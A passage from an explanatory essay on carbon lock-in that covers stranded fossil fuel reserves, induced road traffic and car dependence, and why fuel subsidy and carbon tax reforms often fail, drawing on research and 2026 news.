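Fossil fuel producers have a similar problem with their reserves, the deposits they have found and can extract profitably at current prices. In 2011 *Unburnable Carbon*, a report by the London think tank Carbon Tracker, argued that investors were pricing these companies as if they could sell all their reserves, though governments' climate targets would not allow it. If governments kept to the targets, much of the fuel would become worthless and the companies' shares would fall. Carbon Tracker called this overvaluation the carbon bubble.

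To have an 80% chance of keeping warming below 2°C, the world could emit 886 billion tonnes of CO2 between 2000 and 2050. It had already emitted 321 billion, which left 565 billion. Burning all proven reserves would release 2,795 billion tonnes, so on these figures the world could burn only a fifth of them by 2050. The 100 largest listed coal companies and the 100 largest listed oil and gas companies together held reserves that would release 745 billion tonnes, more than the remaining budget.

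Which reserves are unburnable depends on how much they cost to extract as well as how much carbon they contain. In *The geographical distribution of fossil fuels unused when limiting global warming to 2°C*, Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins (2015) used a model that meets the world's energy demand as cheaply as possible within a carbon budget. In the model, a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and over 80% of coal reserves were still unused in 2050. The share is highest for coal because it emits the most CO2 per unit of energy and because power stations have other options. In *Unextractable fossil fuels in a 1.5°C world*, Dan Welsby and colleagues (2021) repeated the analysis with a tighter limit and found that nearly 60% of oil and gas and 90% of coal would have to stay in the ground.

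Counting only developed reserves, which companies have already committed money to extracting and regulators have approved, largely excludes fossil fuels that might have stayed in the ground until 2050 anyway. *Use of evidence and expertise in UK climate governance*, an article about a proposed coal mine in Cumbria, gives an estimate of 936 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from developed reserves, nearly half of it from coal. That is almost double the 500 billion tonnes that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change allowed from 2020 for an even chance of staying within 1.5°C. Under that limit, companies would have to abandon mines and wells in which they had already invested.

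The order in which mines and wells close also affects emissions, since some emit more than others for the same energy. *Large emission mitigation potential from sequencing fossil fuel extraction infrastructure retirement* examines this for China and notes that researchers have studied power stations much more than mines. China's use of coal grew by 4.5% a year between 2019 and 2024, so most of its mines still have customers.

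### How much owners could lose

Jean-François Mercure and colleagues (2018), in *Macroeconomic impact of stranded fossil fuel assets*, linked a model of the world economy to models of the climate and of how new technologies spread. They found that falling demand for fossil fuels could destroy between $1 trillion and $4 trillion of wealth in today's values. Much of this loss would occur even without new climate policy because cleaner technologies were already spreading. Exporters such as Russia, the United States and Canada would lose, while importers such as China and the European Union could gain by spending less on foreign fuel.

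Gregor Semieniuk and colleagues (2022), in *Stranded fossil-fuel assets translate to major losses for investors in advanced economies*, estimated who would bear the loss if investors stopped expecting weak climate policy and began to expect stricter policy. They calculated the lost profit at each of 43,439 oil and gas production sites, then traced the losses through the shareholdings of 1.8 million companies to the ultimate owners. The total exceeded $1 trillion, and most of it fell on private investors in rich countries, including many people with pension funds, even where the oilfield was elsewhere.

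These sums are mainly stranded profit, the gap between what owners expected to earn and what they would earn, so they depend on how optimistic the owners were. Society as a whole loses less than the owners do. If oil becomes cheaper because fewer people want it, part of the producer's lost income is a saving for those who still buy it. But this transfer can put pension funds and banks in financial trouble as easily as a loss to society as a whole can.

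### Are the reserves overvalued?

Fuel that a company will sell decades from now adds little to its share price today, contrary to what the carbon bubble argument assumes. Even very large unburnable reserves can therefore have a modest value. If a company will make the same profit each year for 40 years and then run out of oil, and investors discount future profits by 10% a year, the first 20 years account for 87% of the company's value. A law that banned production after year 20 would strand half the oil but remove only 13% of the value.

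A fall in the oil price would do far more damage. If the company spends $50 to produce a barrel that sells for $70, a drop to $60 halves its profit in every year, including the next one, and so halves its value. The stronger version of the bubble argument is therefore that weak demand will soon lower prices, and it doesn't require any particular barrel to stay in the ground.

Investors may also doubt that governments will enforce their targets, and so far that has been a reasonable view. *Global Energy Outlook 2026*, from the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, is subtitled *How the World Lost the Goal of 1.5°C* and describes how changes in American policy disrupted expectations about energy and climate. If strict limits would cut a company's value from $100 billion to $60 billion, and investors think there is a one-in-four chance of them, they should value the company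 at $90 billion. If a government then adopts the limits, the shares will fall by a third, even though investors had judged the odds correctly. Neither high prices today nor a later crash would therefore prove that there was a bubble.

Companies write down assets when they revise their price assumptions. In June 2020 BP lowered its long-term assumption for the oil price to $55 a barrel, raised its assumption for the carbon price and announced that it would write off up to $17.5 billion. Fossil fuel companies have since had two windfalls, the first after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and the second after the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. By autumn 2026 oil cost $114 a barrel. Investors who sold their oil shares in 2021 because they feared a carbon bubble missed both windfalls.

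BP, Chevron, ExxonMobil, Shell and TotalEnergies together made $56.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Big Oil scores US$56b windfall on war-driven refining spike*. ABC Color's *Exxon y Chevron disparan sus beneficios impulsadas por los márgenes de refino* (2026) reports that over the first nine months of the year ExxonMobil made a profit of $34.1 billion, up 53% on the year before, and Chevron $24.2 billion, up 154%. These profits were high because fighting in the Middle East and Ukrainian strikes on Russia had put about 10% of the world's fuel-making capacity out of action, which let the refineries still working charge more. The windfall is poor evidence about demand in the 2040s, but it shows that the owners of existing plants can make large profits while the world tries to replace those plants.

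MarineLink's *Big Oil Pockets Near-Record Profits but Spending Restraint Signals Long-Term Doubts* reports that the oil companies mostly used the money to pay off debt and buy back their own shares. Their combined net debt fell from $204 billion in the first quarter to $117 billion in the third. Shell lowered its planned capital spending for 2026 by $1 billion, and Chevron expected to spend near the bottom of its planned range. MarineLink takes this as a sign that the industry has doubts about its long-term future.

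That may be right, but the companies had simpler reasons for caution. They began the year expecting a glut of oil and gas, and prices pushed up by a war may fall when it ends. BIC Magazine's *Exxon, Chevron profits beat forecasts, refining margins surge during wars* reports that executives at both companies expected refining profits to return to more normal levels once the conflicts ended. The companies still made some long-term commitments. ExxonMobil is expanding its refineries, Shell bought a Canadian gas producer for $16.4 billion, and Chevron's joint ventures in Venezuela plan to invest more than $7 billion over five years to more than double their output. The companies seem to doubt that high prices will last, but they aren't acting as if climate policy will soon leave their reserves in the ground.

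### The green paradox

If owners expect strict limits, they might sell their fuel sooner. The German economist Hans-Werner Sinn made this argument in 2008 and called it the green paradox. Suppose an owner can make a profit of $30 on a barrel of oil today or $36 in five years. With interest at 3% a year, the later profit is worth about $31 today, so he waits. Then the government announces a carbon price that will take $10 of the later profit. Waiting is now worth only about $22, so he sells the barrel at once. The announcement has raised emissions before the carbon price begins.

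The effect requires an owner who can increase output quickly and was holding fuel back for a better price. Some low-cost oil exporters fit this description. In Mercure and colleagues' model, losses elsewhere grow if these producers keep output high while demand falls, because they drive higher-cost competitors out of the market. Coal owners fit less well because coal is so plentiful that most of them gain little by saving it for later, and so have few sales to bring forward. Expected limits also discourage companies from opening new mines and oilfields, which reduces later supply and counteracts the effect.

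The measured effect in one American case was small. In *Green Expectations*, Derek Lemoine (2017) studied a climate bill that would have limited emissions from 2013 but failed in the US Senate in 2010. Coal futures rose when the bill collapsed, which suggests that traders had expected it to make coal less valuable later and had therefore stored less of it. Lemoine estimated that the prospect of the bill had added more than 12 million tonnes of CO2, about 0.2% of annual US emissions, which is far too little to cancel the benefit of an effective policy.

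Governments can also avoid much of the problem by applying the charge immediately. If the $10 charge in the example applied from today, the owner would make $20 by selling now and the equivalent of $22 by waiting, so he would leave the oil in the ground for now.

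## Roads, suburbs and daily habits built around the car

The world's billion or so cars belong to many millions of households, so no single owner can decide to retire them, as the owner of a coal station can decide to close it. How far each household drives also depends on roads and neighbourhoods that it cannot change alone. Mattioli, Roberts and colleagues report in *The political economy of car dependence* (2020) that road transport uses about half of the oil that final consumers burn and gets 94% of its energy from oil.

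### The road-building loop

Unruh drew a cycle for American roads as well as one for electricity. The government builds a road, which attracts new drivers and gives existing drivers more places to go. Drivers pay fuel tax and registration fees, which the government spends on more roads.

From early on, makers of cement, paving bricks and rubber lobbied for roads alongside the motoring clubs. Mattioli and colleagues find that supporters of road building argue in a boom that the country needs roads to carry the extra traffic, and in a slump that it needs them to revive growth. This makes the economic case for roads hard to refute.

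The loop rests on two claims that researchers can test separately, that new roads create traffic and that traffic leads to new roads.

### Do new roads create traffic?

Cities with more highways have more driving, but that alone doesn't show that the highways cause it. Officials may build where traffic is already growing, or they may build to prop up a declining city, which would hide the effect of the road. Duranton and Turner (2011), in *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion*, addressed this problem using historical routes and plans. They studied 228 American metropolitan areas in 1983, 1993 and 2003, and predicted how much interstate highway each had from explorers' routes of 1835 to 1850, the railways of 1898 and a 1947 highway plan. Many modern highways follow these lines, which were drawn too early to be a response to the traffic in the study. The method assumes that, among areas of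 similar population and geography, the old routes affect today's traffic only through today's highways.

The result is an elasticity, the percentage change in driving for each 1% change in highway lanes. It was 0.86 in a simple comparison between areas, 1.00 when Duranton and Turner followed the same areas over time, and 1.03 with the old maps. An area that adds 10% to its highways therefore gets about 10% more driving on them, so they stay about as crowded as before. The rough size of the effect is more certain than the exact figure, since the explorers' routes alone give 0.75 and the 1947 plan alone gives 1.10. City Observatory's *The Fundamental, Global Law of Road Congestion*, a commentary hostile to urban highways, reports a nearly identical result from Japan.

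Duranton and Turner attribute 19–29% of the extra traffic that follows road building to lorries and other commercial vehicles, 9–39% to residents driving more, and 5–21% to people moving into the area. Drivers switching from other roads account for no more than 10%. The breakdown is rough, as the lower figures add up to only a third of the increase and the upper ones to nearly all of it. It matters for the climate because people who move to a city with better roads stop driving somewhere else, so their traffic is not all additional.

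The same reasoning applies to public transport. If a new bus service takes some drivers off a crowded highway, the free space attracts others. Duranton and Turner found no evidence that areas with more buses had less highway traffic, though too few areas had light rail for them to test it separately.

### Does traffic lead to new roads?

The evidence for the other half of the loop is weaker. Between 1983 and 2003, traffic on interstates in the average area rose by 105%, while their total lane length rose by only 12%. If driving grows in proportion to road space, the new lanes explain about 12 percentage points of the rise in traffic. Most of the rise must have had other causes, such as growth in population and income.

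Duranton and Turner conclude that governments allocated highways with little or no regard for traffic. Their estimates suggest that areas with less demand for travel may even have received slightly more new road. There could still be a national loop in which fuel tax from driving pays for roads that lead to more driving, because a government can collect the tax in one city and spend it in another. The loop may also have been stronger earlier, since most of the interstate system already existed by 1983.

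Funding for roads can run short. The US Congress last raised the federal fuel tax in 1993, and since 2008 it has repeatedly topped up the highway fund from general revenue. Road building also provokes opposition when it takes homes and parks, as it did in the North American "freeway revolts" and the British anti-motorway protests.

### Why street layouts last

A car lasts perhaps 15 years. A building lasts 20 to 30 years in places such as China and over a century in Australia, according to Seto and colleagues. The street outside can outlast both. Streets mark the boundaries between properties and usually have pipes and cables beneath them. A single owner can replace a house, but moving the street means buying land from many owners at once. Cities also rebuild one plot at a time, so each new building has to fit the existing street.

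Street layout affects how much people drive because it determines how far they have to travel between places. Two houses whose gardens touch may be a kilometre apart by road if each stands on its own cul-de-sac. In *A century of sprawl in the United States* (2015), Christopher Barrington-Leigh and Adam Millard-Ball measured how well streets connect, partly by counting how many meet at each junction, from one at a dead end to four at a crossroads. American streets were becoming less connected well before most households had a car. This continued until about 1994, when developers began to build more connected streets again. Places that started with poorly connected streets tended to keep them, even as they grew.

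*Global trends toward urban street-network sprawl* (2020) found that streets in new developments had become less connected since 1975 in 90% of the 134 most populous countries. Many of these countries still have relatively few cars but are building streets where people will need a car to get around.

### How much density changes driving

Reid Ewing and Robert Cervero combined the results of earlier research in *Travel and the Built Environment* (2010) and found that a neighbourhood's location affected driving more than its density. By their estimates, the elasticity for density was only −0.04, so doubling density would cut driving by about 3%, while halving the distance to the city centre would cut it by about 14%. Denser building, which planners often hope will reduce driving, may therefore do little if it is far from jobs and shops.

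Differences in driving between neighbourhoods may also reflect residents' existing preferences, since someone who dislikes driving may choose a flat near a station. Mark Stevens (2017) tried to allow for this in *Does Compact Development Make People Drive Less?*, which drew on 37 studies. He estimated that the elasticity of driving with respect to density was −0.22, meaning that doubling density would reduce driving by about 14%. He concluded that this effect was fairly small and that planners should not rely on it, but Ewing and Cervero replied that it was large enough to be worthwhile.

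Much of this dispute is about what counts as a small effect. A 14% cut is large for a single policy, but few established suburbs will double their density within a couple of decades. The objection that people choose neighbourhoods to suit their travel preferences also has limits. If people who would like to drive less cannot find a suitable home, building one lets them drive less without changing their preferences.

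### Five elements of car dependence

Mattioli and colleagues call a transport system car-dependent when people must use cars heavily to meet their basic needs and cars have largely displaced lower-carbon ways of travelling. They trace car dependence to five elements that reinforce one another.

A car factory has to run at about 85% of capacity to break even, so manufacturers keep production up when demand is weak and let prices fall. Whole regions depend on these factories for work, so governments tend to rescue the industry in a recession without much lobbying.

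Car infrastructure includes parking and traffic rules as well as roads. In many cities, authorities gave cars priority on the street well before most travellers had a car, confining pedestrians to crossings and removing trams. When rules require new buildings to include parking, people who don't drive share the cost.

Public money also supported suburban sprawl. From the 1930s, the US Federal Housing Administration favoured finance for detached suburban houses over homes in city centres. Suburban residents then had good reason to vote for roads and against subsidies for buses they could not use.

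The fourth element is neglected public transport. Britain deregulated its buses outside London in the 1980s, expecting competition to improve them. A few large companies came to dominate, fares rose and passenger numbers fell. In the 1960s, Hamburg had dealt with uncoordinated competition between operators by setting up a regional association that planned routes and divided revenue among them. Other German-speaking cities copied it, and public transport use increased.

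Car culture, the last of the five, covers everyday routines and the meanings people attach to cars, such as freedom, adulthood or status. Mattioli and colleagues argue that this culture would keep people driving for some time even if the industry stopped advertising and lobbying.

They describe the result as a single self-reinforcing system, with links running in both directions between its elements. But their narrative review doesn't measure how strong any link is, and its evidence on suburbs comes mostly from English-speaking countries. One link also seems to conflict with Duranton and Turner's finding that more buses made no detectable difference to traffic. If poor public transport makes people buy cars, better public transport ought to reduce traffic. Both can be true, because a good bus service may free one household from needing a car while other drivers fill the space it leaves on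 the highway. In that case, public transport reduces car dependence without necessarily reducing emissions.

### Habit and social norms

Owning a car changes the price of every later journey. Suppose a household makes 400 journeys a year. A bus can serve 350 of them at $5 each, and the other 50 need a taxi at $25 each, for a total of $3,000. A car would cost $3,000 a year to own and $3 a journey to run, for a total of $4,200, so the household is better off without one. But if it buys a car anyway, perhaps for the 50 journeys the bus can't serve, each drive then costs $2 less than the bus, and the household stops taking the bus too.

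Cars lose their value quickly, so a household that sells one loses much of the purchase price. Mattioli and colleagues suggest this may be why households are quicker to get a car when their circumstances change than to give one up when the change reverses.

Habit adds to the effect of cost. Someone who drives to work every day may not know that a new bus route exists, and it is hard to tell this person from one who drives because there is no bus. Trials that change conditions for a short time can help distinguish the two. In one trial, described by Seto and colleagues, drivers received a free bus pass for a month. A month after it expired, they were still using the bus more than before, although the fare was back to normal. It is doubtful whether such changes last. In a review of 77 attempts to change travel behaviour, fewer than a fifth of the studies were rated methodologically strong,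 and car use fell in only half of those.

Social norms turn some habits into political issues. The United States introduced a 55-mile-per-hour speed limit to save fuel during the oil crises of the 1970s and abolished it in 1995. Germans have strongly resisted a general limit on the autobahn. Fear of traffic also reinforces itself, because parents who drive their children to school for safety add to the traffic that worries other parents. Norms can still change within a generation, as they have for smoking.

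### Replacing the engine

Electric cars let a country cut most of the carbon from driving without changing its streets or habits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (2021) estimated that a medium-sized electric car bought in Europe that year would have lifetime greenhouse gas emissions 66–69% lower than a petrol one, including those from making the battery. In China, which burns more coal for electricity, the saving was 37–45%.

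Electric car sales have grown much faster than the share of electric cars on the road. The International Energy Agency counted more than 17 million electric cars sold in 2024, including plug-in hybrids, which was over a fifth of all new cars. Only about 4% of the world's cars were electric by the end of that year. In Norway, which is furthest ahead, fully electric models made up 89% of new cars in 2024 but only about 27% of cars on the road that September, when they overtook petrol cars. Diesel cars were still the largest group.

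The fleet changes more slowly than new sales because cars last for years. If every car lasts 15 years, owners replace two-thirds of the fleet in ten. Suppose the electric share of sales rises steadily from 20% to 100% over those ten years, averaging 60%. Starting from almost no electric cars, the fleet will be about 40% electric (60% of two-thirds) when the last new petrol car is sold. Scrapping petrol cars early would speed this up, but it is so expensive that governments have concentrated on new sales.

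In 2023 the European Union adopted a rule that from 2035 new cars and vans must emit no CO2 from the exhaust. Carmakers and several member governments objected, and in December 2025 the European Commission proposed to weaken the rule. Manufacturers would have to cut exhaust emissions by 90% from 2021 levels instead of 100%, so they could keep selling some hybrids and petrol cars. They would make up for the remaining 10% with low-carbon European steel and cleaner fuels. The proposal needed approval from the European Parliament and the member governments to become law. A petrol car sold in 2036 would still be running in 2050 if it lasted 15 years.

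Electric cars leave most of the five elements in place. They need the same roads and parking, and households in distant suburbs still need a car just as much. *Overcoming urban car dependence* argues that national transport policy has favoured better engines over better transport systems, and that carmakers are using the switch to electricity to sell larger cars. One part of Unruh's loop weakens, because drivers of electric cars pay no fuel tax. Governments that want to keep building roads will need other revenue, such as a charge per kilometre.

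### Changing the city

Duranton and Turner concluded that charging drivers to use busy roads was the main remaining way to reduce congestion, since building roads and adding buses had not worked. A charge discourages the new drivers who would otherwise fill the freed space. In January 2025, New York began charging most car drivers $9 to enter Manhattan below 60th Street at busy times. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority, which runs the city's public transport, estimated that about 11% fewer vehicles entered the area in the first year. Driving can therefore respond quickly to price, even where the street plan is two centuries old. But most people who work in that part of Manhattan already commuted by public transport. In a suburb without trains, a similar charge would mostly make people pay more for trips they still had to make by car.

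Providing alternatives to driving takes a long time. In Vienna, the car's share of residents' trips fell from 40% in 1993 to 27% in 2014, according to travel surveys. During that period the city extended its underground, charged for street parking in more districts and cut the price of an annual public transport ticket to €365. Vienna was already dense and had kept its trams, so a city built around the car would probably need longer.

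## Why fuel subsidies are hard to remove

A household in a suburb without buses can do little to avoid paying more when the price of petrol rises. Where many voters live like this, governments are reluctant to let the price rise, and many spend public money to hold it down. Cheap fuel encourages people to buy larger cars and live further from work, so removing a subsidy hurts them more the longer it has lasted.

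### Explicit and implicit subsidies

Fuel has an explicit subsidy when it sells for less than it costs to supply. An implicit subsidy is the environmental damage and ordinary sales tax that the price leaves out. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the International Energy Agency (IEA) both measure explicit subsidies by comparing prices:

explicit subsidy = (supply cost − price paid) × quantity of fuel

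For a country that exports fuel, the supply cost includes the income it gives up by selling fuel at home instead of abroad. Suppose a state oil company makes petrol for 20 cents a litre and sells it at home for 30 cents, when foreign buyers would pay 80. The company loses no cash, but by this measure, the subsidy is 50 cents a litre. Citizens may see the low price as their fair share of the country's oil.

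*Underpriced and Overused* (Black, Celniak and colleagues, 2025), the IMF's latest count, puts explicit subsidies at $725 billion in 2024, about half their 2022 peak. It cites an IEA estimate of $620 billion for 2023, which uses the same method but covers fewer countries. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, reports a higher joint total with the IEA of $916 billion for 2024 in *Government support for fossil fuels remains high* (2025). That total also draws on an inventory of individual government measures, including tax breaks and help for producers.

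Implicit subsidies are far larger, at $6.7 trillion in 2024. Suppose a litre of petrol costs 85 cents to supply and does 70 cents' worth of damage. A country that sells it for 60 cents gives an explicit subsidy of 25 cents and an implicit one of 70. A country that sells it for $1.20 gives no explicit subsidy and collects 35 cents in tax, but that covers only half the damage, which leaves an implicit subsidy of 35 cents. By this definition, all 25 countries whose prices the IMF paper lists subsidise petrol, including France and Britain, where drivers pay heavy fuel taxes.

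Critics object to calling underpriced environmental costs a subsidy. The National Center for Energy Analytics, an American think tank sympathetic to fossil fuels, argues that a count of subsidies should measure only what governments spend, and it calls the larger figures exaggerated (NCEA 2025). Black and colleagues accept that some readers may prefer the term "underpriced environmental costs" to "subsidies".

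The inputs to the IMF's implicit subsidy figure are a more serious problem than its name. The IMF values the damage from a tonne of CO2 at $85, and climate damage makes up 32% of the combined total of explicit and implicit subsidies. Local air pollution makes up 39%. This share depends on the value the IMF places on avoiding a death, which is lower in poorer countries. As a result, the pollution from a unit of coal counts for much less in India than in Britain, although India's emission rates are relatively high and many people there are exposed. Another 16% comes from congestion, accidents and road wear, which electric cars also cause. The implicit figure is a rough estimate of damage and a poor guide to how much money governments hand over.

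Coal receives practically no explicit subsidy, so explicit subsidies explain little of the world's continued use of it. Black and colleagues calculate that ending all explicit subsidies would leave global CO2 emissions in 2035 only 6% lower than under current policies. Also charging for the damage fuels cause would leave them 46% lower. Explicit subsidies matter most in oil-exporting countries. *Global progress and backsliding on gasoline taxes and subsidies* (Michael Ross, Chad Hazlett and Paasha Mahdavi, 2017) found that 22 countries, all of them oil exporters, accounted for 95% of fuel subsidies, according to the Center for Global Development.

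### Who gains and who loses

Rich households receive most of the subsidy money because they use most of the fuel. In the 87 countries for which Black and colleagues had household data, the richest tenth received 25% of explicit subsidies and the poorest tenth 3.5%. But poor households depend on the subsidy slightly more. Without compensation, removing it would cost a typical household in the poorest tenth 0.46% of its purchasing power, compared with 0.38% in the richest tenth.

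Rich households can receive more money from a fuel subsidy even though poor households lose a larger share of their budgets when it ends. In a hypothetical example, a rich household spends $50,000 a year, including $2,000 on fuel, and a poor one spends $5,000, including $250 on fuel. If the government ends the subsidy, the price of fuel rises by 40%, and both households buy as much fuel as before, the rich household pays another $800 a year and the poor one another $100. The rich household received eight times as much from the subsidy, but the increase takes 1.6% of its budget, compared with 2% of the poor household's.

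The government has saved $900. It could give each household $200, which would leave the poor one $100 better off, and still keep $500. But the price rises today, and the payments are only a promise. If the poor household thinks there is a 40% chance of receiving the money, the promise is worth $80 to it, less than the $100 it is sure to lose. The household would then have good reason to oppose the reform, even though it would gain if the government kept its word.

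Average losses also understate the harm to the people with most reason to protest. Some poor households would lose four to seven times as much as the typical household in their income group, for instance because they drive long distances. According to Black and colleagues, compensating the poorest fifth for a typical loss would take 9% of the money saved, and setting the payment high enough for those hit harder than most would take 28%. Even the higher payment would leave most of the savings, so finding the right people and persuading them that the money will come is harder than funding the compensation.

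### How long price rises last

Ross, Hazlett and Mahdavi found that petrol taxes rose in 83 countries and fell in 46 between 2003 and 2015, but the average tax worldwide fell by 13% because consumption grew faster in countries with low taxes.

Martinez-Alvarez, Hazlett and colleagues (2022), from the same research group, later measured how long reforms lasted in 19 oil exporters that subsidised petrol for most of 1990 to 2015. Their paper, *Political leadership has limited impact on fossil fuel taxes and subsidies*, counted a reform whenever the government raised the price by at least 10% in a month, and a failure whenever the subsidy returned to its old level. Of 118 reforms, 62% had failed within a year and 87% within five years.

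Governments openly reversed only 15% of the reforms within five years. Inflation or a falling currency wiped out the price increase in another 25%, and a rise in the world price of oil did so in 47%. In April 1999, for example, Iran raised the price of petrol from 200 to 350 rials a litre and never lowered it, but within six months oil prices had risen so much that the subsidy was as large as before.

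This is a strict test. Suppose petrol costs 80 cents to supply and a government raises its price from 40 cents to 60, which halves the subsidy. If the supply cost then rises to $1, the subsidy returns to 40 cents and the reform counts as a failure, even though the subsidy would have been 60 cents without it. Oil prices rose for much of the period, which made such failures more common. The results show that a single price rise rarely ends a subsidy, but not that most governments give in to protesters.

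Reform also seems to depend little on who governs. Leaders who had won the United Nations' highest environmental award did no better than others at raising petrol taxes. The 2035 Initiative's *Political constraints are frustrating fossil fuel tax and subsidy reforms*, which summarises related work on 157 countries, reports no association between reforms and elections, democratic accountability or the quality of the bureaucracy.

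### Four countries that tried more than once

Iran's reform of December 2010 was among the largest anywhere. The price of rationed petrol rose from 1,000 to 4,000 rials a litre, and every person who registered received 455,000 rials a month, then worth about $45. The government put the first payment into people's bank accounts before the price rose and let them withdraw it on the day of the increase. There was little unrest. But the payments cost more than the higher prices brought in, and inflation and a collapsing currency then reduced the real value of both the payments and the new fuel prices. By 2019 the monthly payment was worth about $4.

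In November 2019 Iran raised petrol prices again, this time overnight and without warning. The ration price rose by half, and the price beyond the ration tripled. The government began making new payments within days, but protests had already spread across the country. Amnesty International documented more than 300 deaths as security forces suppressed the protests. The government kept the higher prices.

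Nigeria ended its petrol subsidy on 1 January 2012, and the price rose from 65 naira a litre to about 141. After two weeks of strikes and protests, the government cut it to 97. Most Nigerians had seen no compensation by then. In May 2023, on the day he took office, President Bola Tinubu announced that the subsidy would end, and within two months the price had roughly tripled to more than 600 naira. He promised cash to 15 million households, but only a minority of them received it in the first year. The government also let the naira float, and as it fell, imported petrol became more expensive while the pump price stayed the same. The state oil company absorbed the difference, which brought the subsidy back until large price rises in September and October 2024. Protesters that year demanded a return to cheap petrol, but the government refused.

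Indonesia's President Joko Widodo raised the petrol price from 6,500 to 8,500 rupiah a litre in November 2014 and gave poor families cash payments. Oil prices were falling sharply, so the pump price dropped to 7,600 rupiah when he abolished the petrol subsidy in January 2015. He moved much of the money to roads and other public works. When oil prices recovered, the government stopped passing on the cost and left the state oil company to bear it. By 2022 energy subsidies and compensation were costing the budget about 500 trillion rupiah, more than $30 billion.

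Ecuador removed its subsidies on petrol and diesel together in October 2019, and diesel more than doubled in price. Transport workers and indigenous organisations blocked roads and forced the government to leave the capital. It restored the subsidies within two weeks. President Daniel Noboa cut the subsidies one fuel at a time, starting with the most widely used grades of petrol in 2024. In September 2025 he raised diesel from $1.80 to $2.80 a gallon and offered payments to transport operators and farmers. Indigenous organisations went on strike for a month, but most transport operators did not join, and the new price was still in place when the strike ended. Noboa also declared states of emergency and sent in troops, so the payments alone do not explain why the increase survived. Ecuador uses the US dollar, which protects its reform from the currency falls that undid reforms in Iran and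 Nigeria.

### Fuel taxes and carbon charges

Countries that already tax fuel meet much the same resistance when they try to raise the tax. France's carbon tax stood at €44.60 a tonne in 2018 and was due to reach €55 in January 2019. Rising oil prices had already made diesel more expensive. In November 2018 drivers in yellow safety vests began blocking roundabouts, and in December the government cancelled the increase. Most of the revenue had gone into the general budget, so drivers had little reason to expect to get the money back.

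Thomas Douenne and Adrien Fabre (2022), in *Yellow Vests, Pessimistic Beliefs, and Carbon Tax Aversion*, tested whether a rebate would have helped. In early 2019 they surveyed about 3,000 French people on a carbon tax that would return its revenue equally to every adult, €110 a year each. They estimated that 70% of households would gain, but only 14% of respondents thought their own household would, and 70% rejected the policy. Telling people that they were likely to gain changed few minds, and opponents tended to dismiss this information. The survey took place during the protests, which probably made people more hostile. Even so, people who distrust the government have a reason to doubt its calculations as well as its promises.

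People can keep doubting that they will be compensated even after years of payments, as happened in Canada. From 2019, in provinces without a similar scheme, the federal government put a charge on the carbon in fuel and returned about 90% of the revenue to households. The parliamentary budget office calculated that most households received more than they paid. But *Limited impacts of carbon tax rebate programmes on public support for carbon pricing* (Mildenberger et al., 2022) found that many Canadians didn't know about the rebate or underestimated it. Telling them the true amount did not raise support, and may have lowered it among Conservative voters.

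The charge rose every spring. Drivers paid it whenever they filled the tank, but the rebate came four times a year. In 2023 the government exempted heating oil for three years, which suggested to everyone else that the charge was negotiable. The Conservatives campaigned to abolish it, and in March 2025 the new Liberal prime minister, Mark Carney, set the consumer charge to zero from 1 April. He kept the carbon price for large industrial emitters, whose cost households seldom see.

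### After the closure of the Strait of Hormuz

By 12 June 2026, 113 countries had changed their energy policy in response to the war in Iran, according to Pew Research Center (2026), which used IEA records. Of these, 92 had given consumers some support, 55 had acted through taxes and 32 had subsidised fuel. In an earlier count, the Financial Times' *Energy tax cuts spread to 39 economies as fuel prices jump*, 19 of the 39 economies were European, even though the IMF had warned against support for everyone regardless of need. Most of these tax cuts will not appear in the IMF's figure for explicit subsidies, which counts a tax cut only if it takes the price below the supply cost.

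India held down pump prices by adjusting fuel duties and making its oil companies sell at a loss. *Fuel crisis* (Mitra, 2026), a column that praises the policy, puts the cost to public finances at more than 1 trillion rupees, or over $10 billion. Indonesia kept prices fixed and, as its budget came under strain, cut back free school meals to save $2.3 billion (Abraham, 2026, *From pumps to power grids*). Fuel was so much cheaper in Slovenia than in Austria that Austrian drivers crossed the border to fill up, and some filling stations ran dry. The Slovenian government limited private drivers to 50 litres a day.

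Some governments let prices rise. Sri Lanka, which had recently come through a financial crisis, raised fuel prices three times in March and rationed fuel. Egypt raised petrol prices and public transport fares to protect its budget, as Pulse's *From the UK to Egypt, Slovenia, and Australia* reports. Both countries import much of their oil, and as it became more expensive, they were less able to afford to shield consumers from the cost.

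Germany cut its fuel tax by 17 cents a litre for two months, but temporary cuts don't always end on time. In 2022 Britain cut fuel duty by 5p a litre for a planned 12 months. Successive governments renewed the cut, and it was still in force in April 2026, according to The Irish Times' *How other countries are responding to surging oil prices* (2026). The government planned to start restoring the duty that September but was already under pressure to wait. The IMF warned, in an article republished by the business association EACCNY, that many of the 2026 measures had no clear end date or cost estimate. However, emergency support usually shrinks once prices fall, as it did between 2022 and 2024.

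### What makes a reform last

Compensation is most useful at the start. In 2010, Iran paid people before raising prices, so they didn't have to trust that the money would come. In 2019, it raised prices first. But compensation didn't protect the 2010 reform from inflation, and years of rebates didn't keep Canada's carbon charge in place. Removing a subsidy when oil is cheap also helps mainly at the start. Indonesia was able to abolish one while the pump price fell, but this didn't settle what would happen when oil prices rose again.

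Lasting reform needs a fuel price that keeps up with costs. If the government fixes the pump price, it has to push through another reform every time oil prices rise or the currency falls, and these two causes account for most of the failures that Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues recorded. A rule that adjusts the price every month removes the need for repeated decisions and makes each increase smaller. But governments can still suspend the rule. Ecuador introduced monthly adjustments in 2020, when oil was cheap, and froze prices in October 2021, after oil had recovered.

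Such a rule is easier to keep if people can use less fuel. Julie Rozenberg and Jesse Worker (2026), in *Avoiding the Subsidy Trap*, point out that the European Union cut its use of natural gas by 17% between 2021 and 2025, which softened the effect of the 2026 price rise. Martinez-Alvarez and colleagues conclude that leaders would do better to make clean energy cheaper and more available than to make fossil fuels more expensive. Clean energy probably should come first, since a driver who can take a train or charge an electric car loses less when petrol prices rise. But cheap petrol also gives drivers less reason to buy an electric car, so a government that keeps the subsidy has to spend more on the alternative.

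## How climate policy gets reversed

Oil prices and inflation undo most fuel-price reforms without anyone voting to end them. Laws that support clean power or limit emissions more often end because a legislature, regulator or court decides to end them, and companies with money at stake try to influence all three.

Institutional lock-in reinforces itself because a company that profits from a rule can spend the money on defending it and winning others. Seto and colleagues add that politicians rarely look beyond the next election and tend to leave existing laws alone. But this inertia should also protect climate laws once they pass, so it can't explain why governments repeal them.

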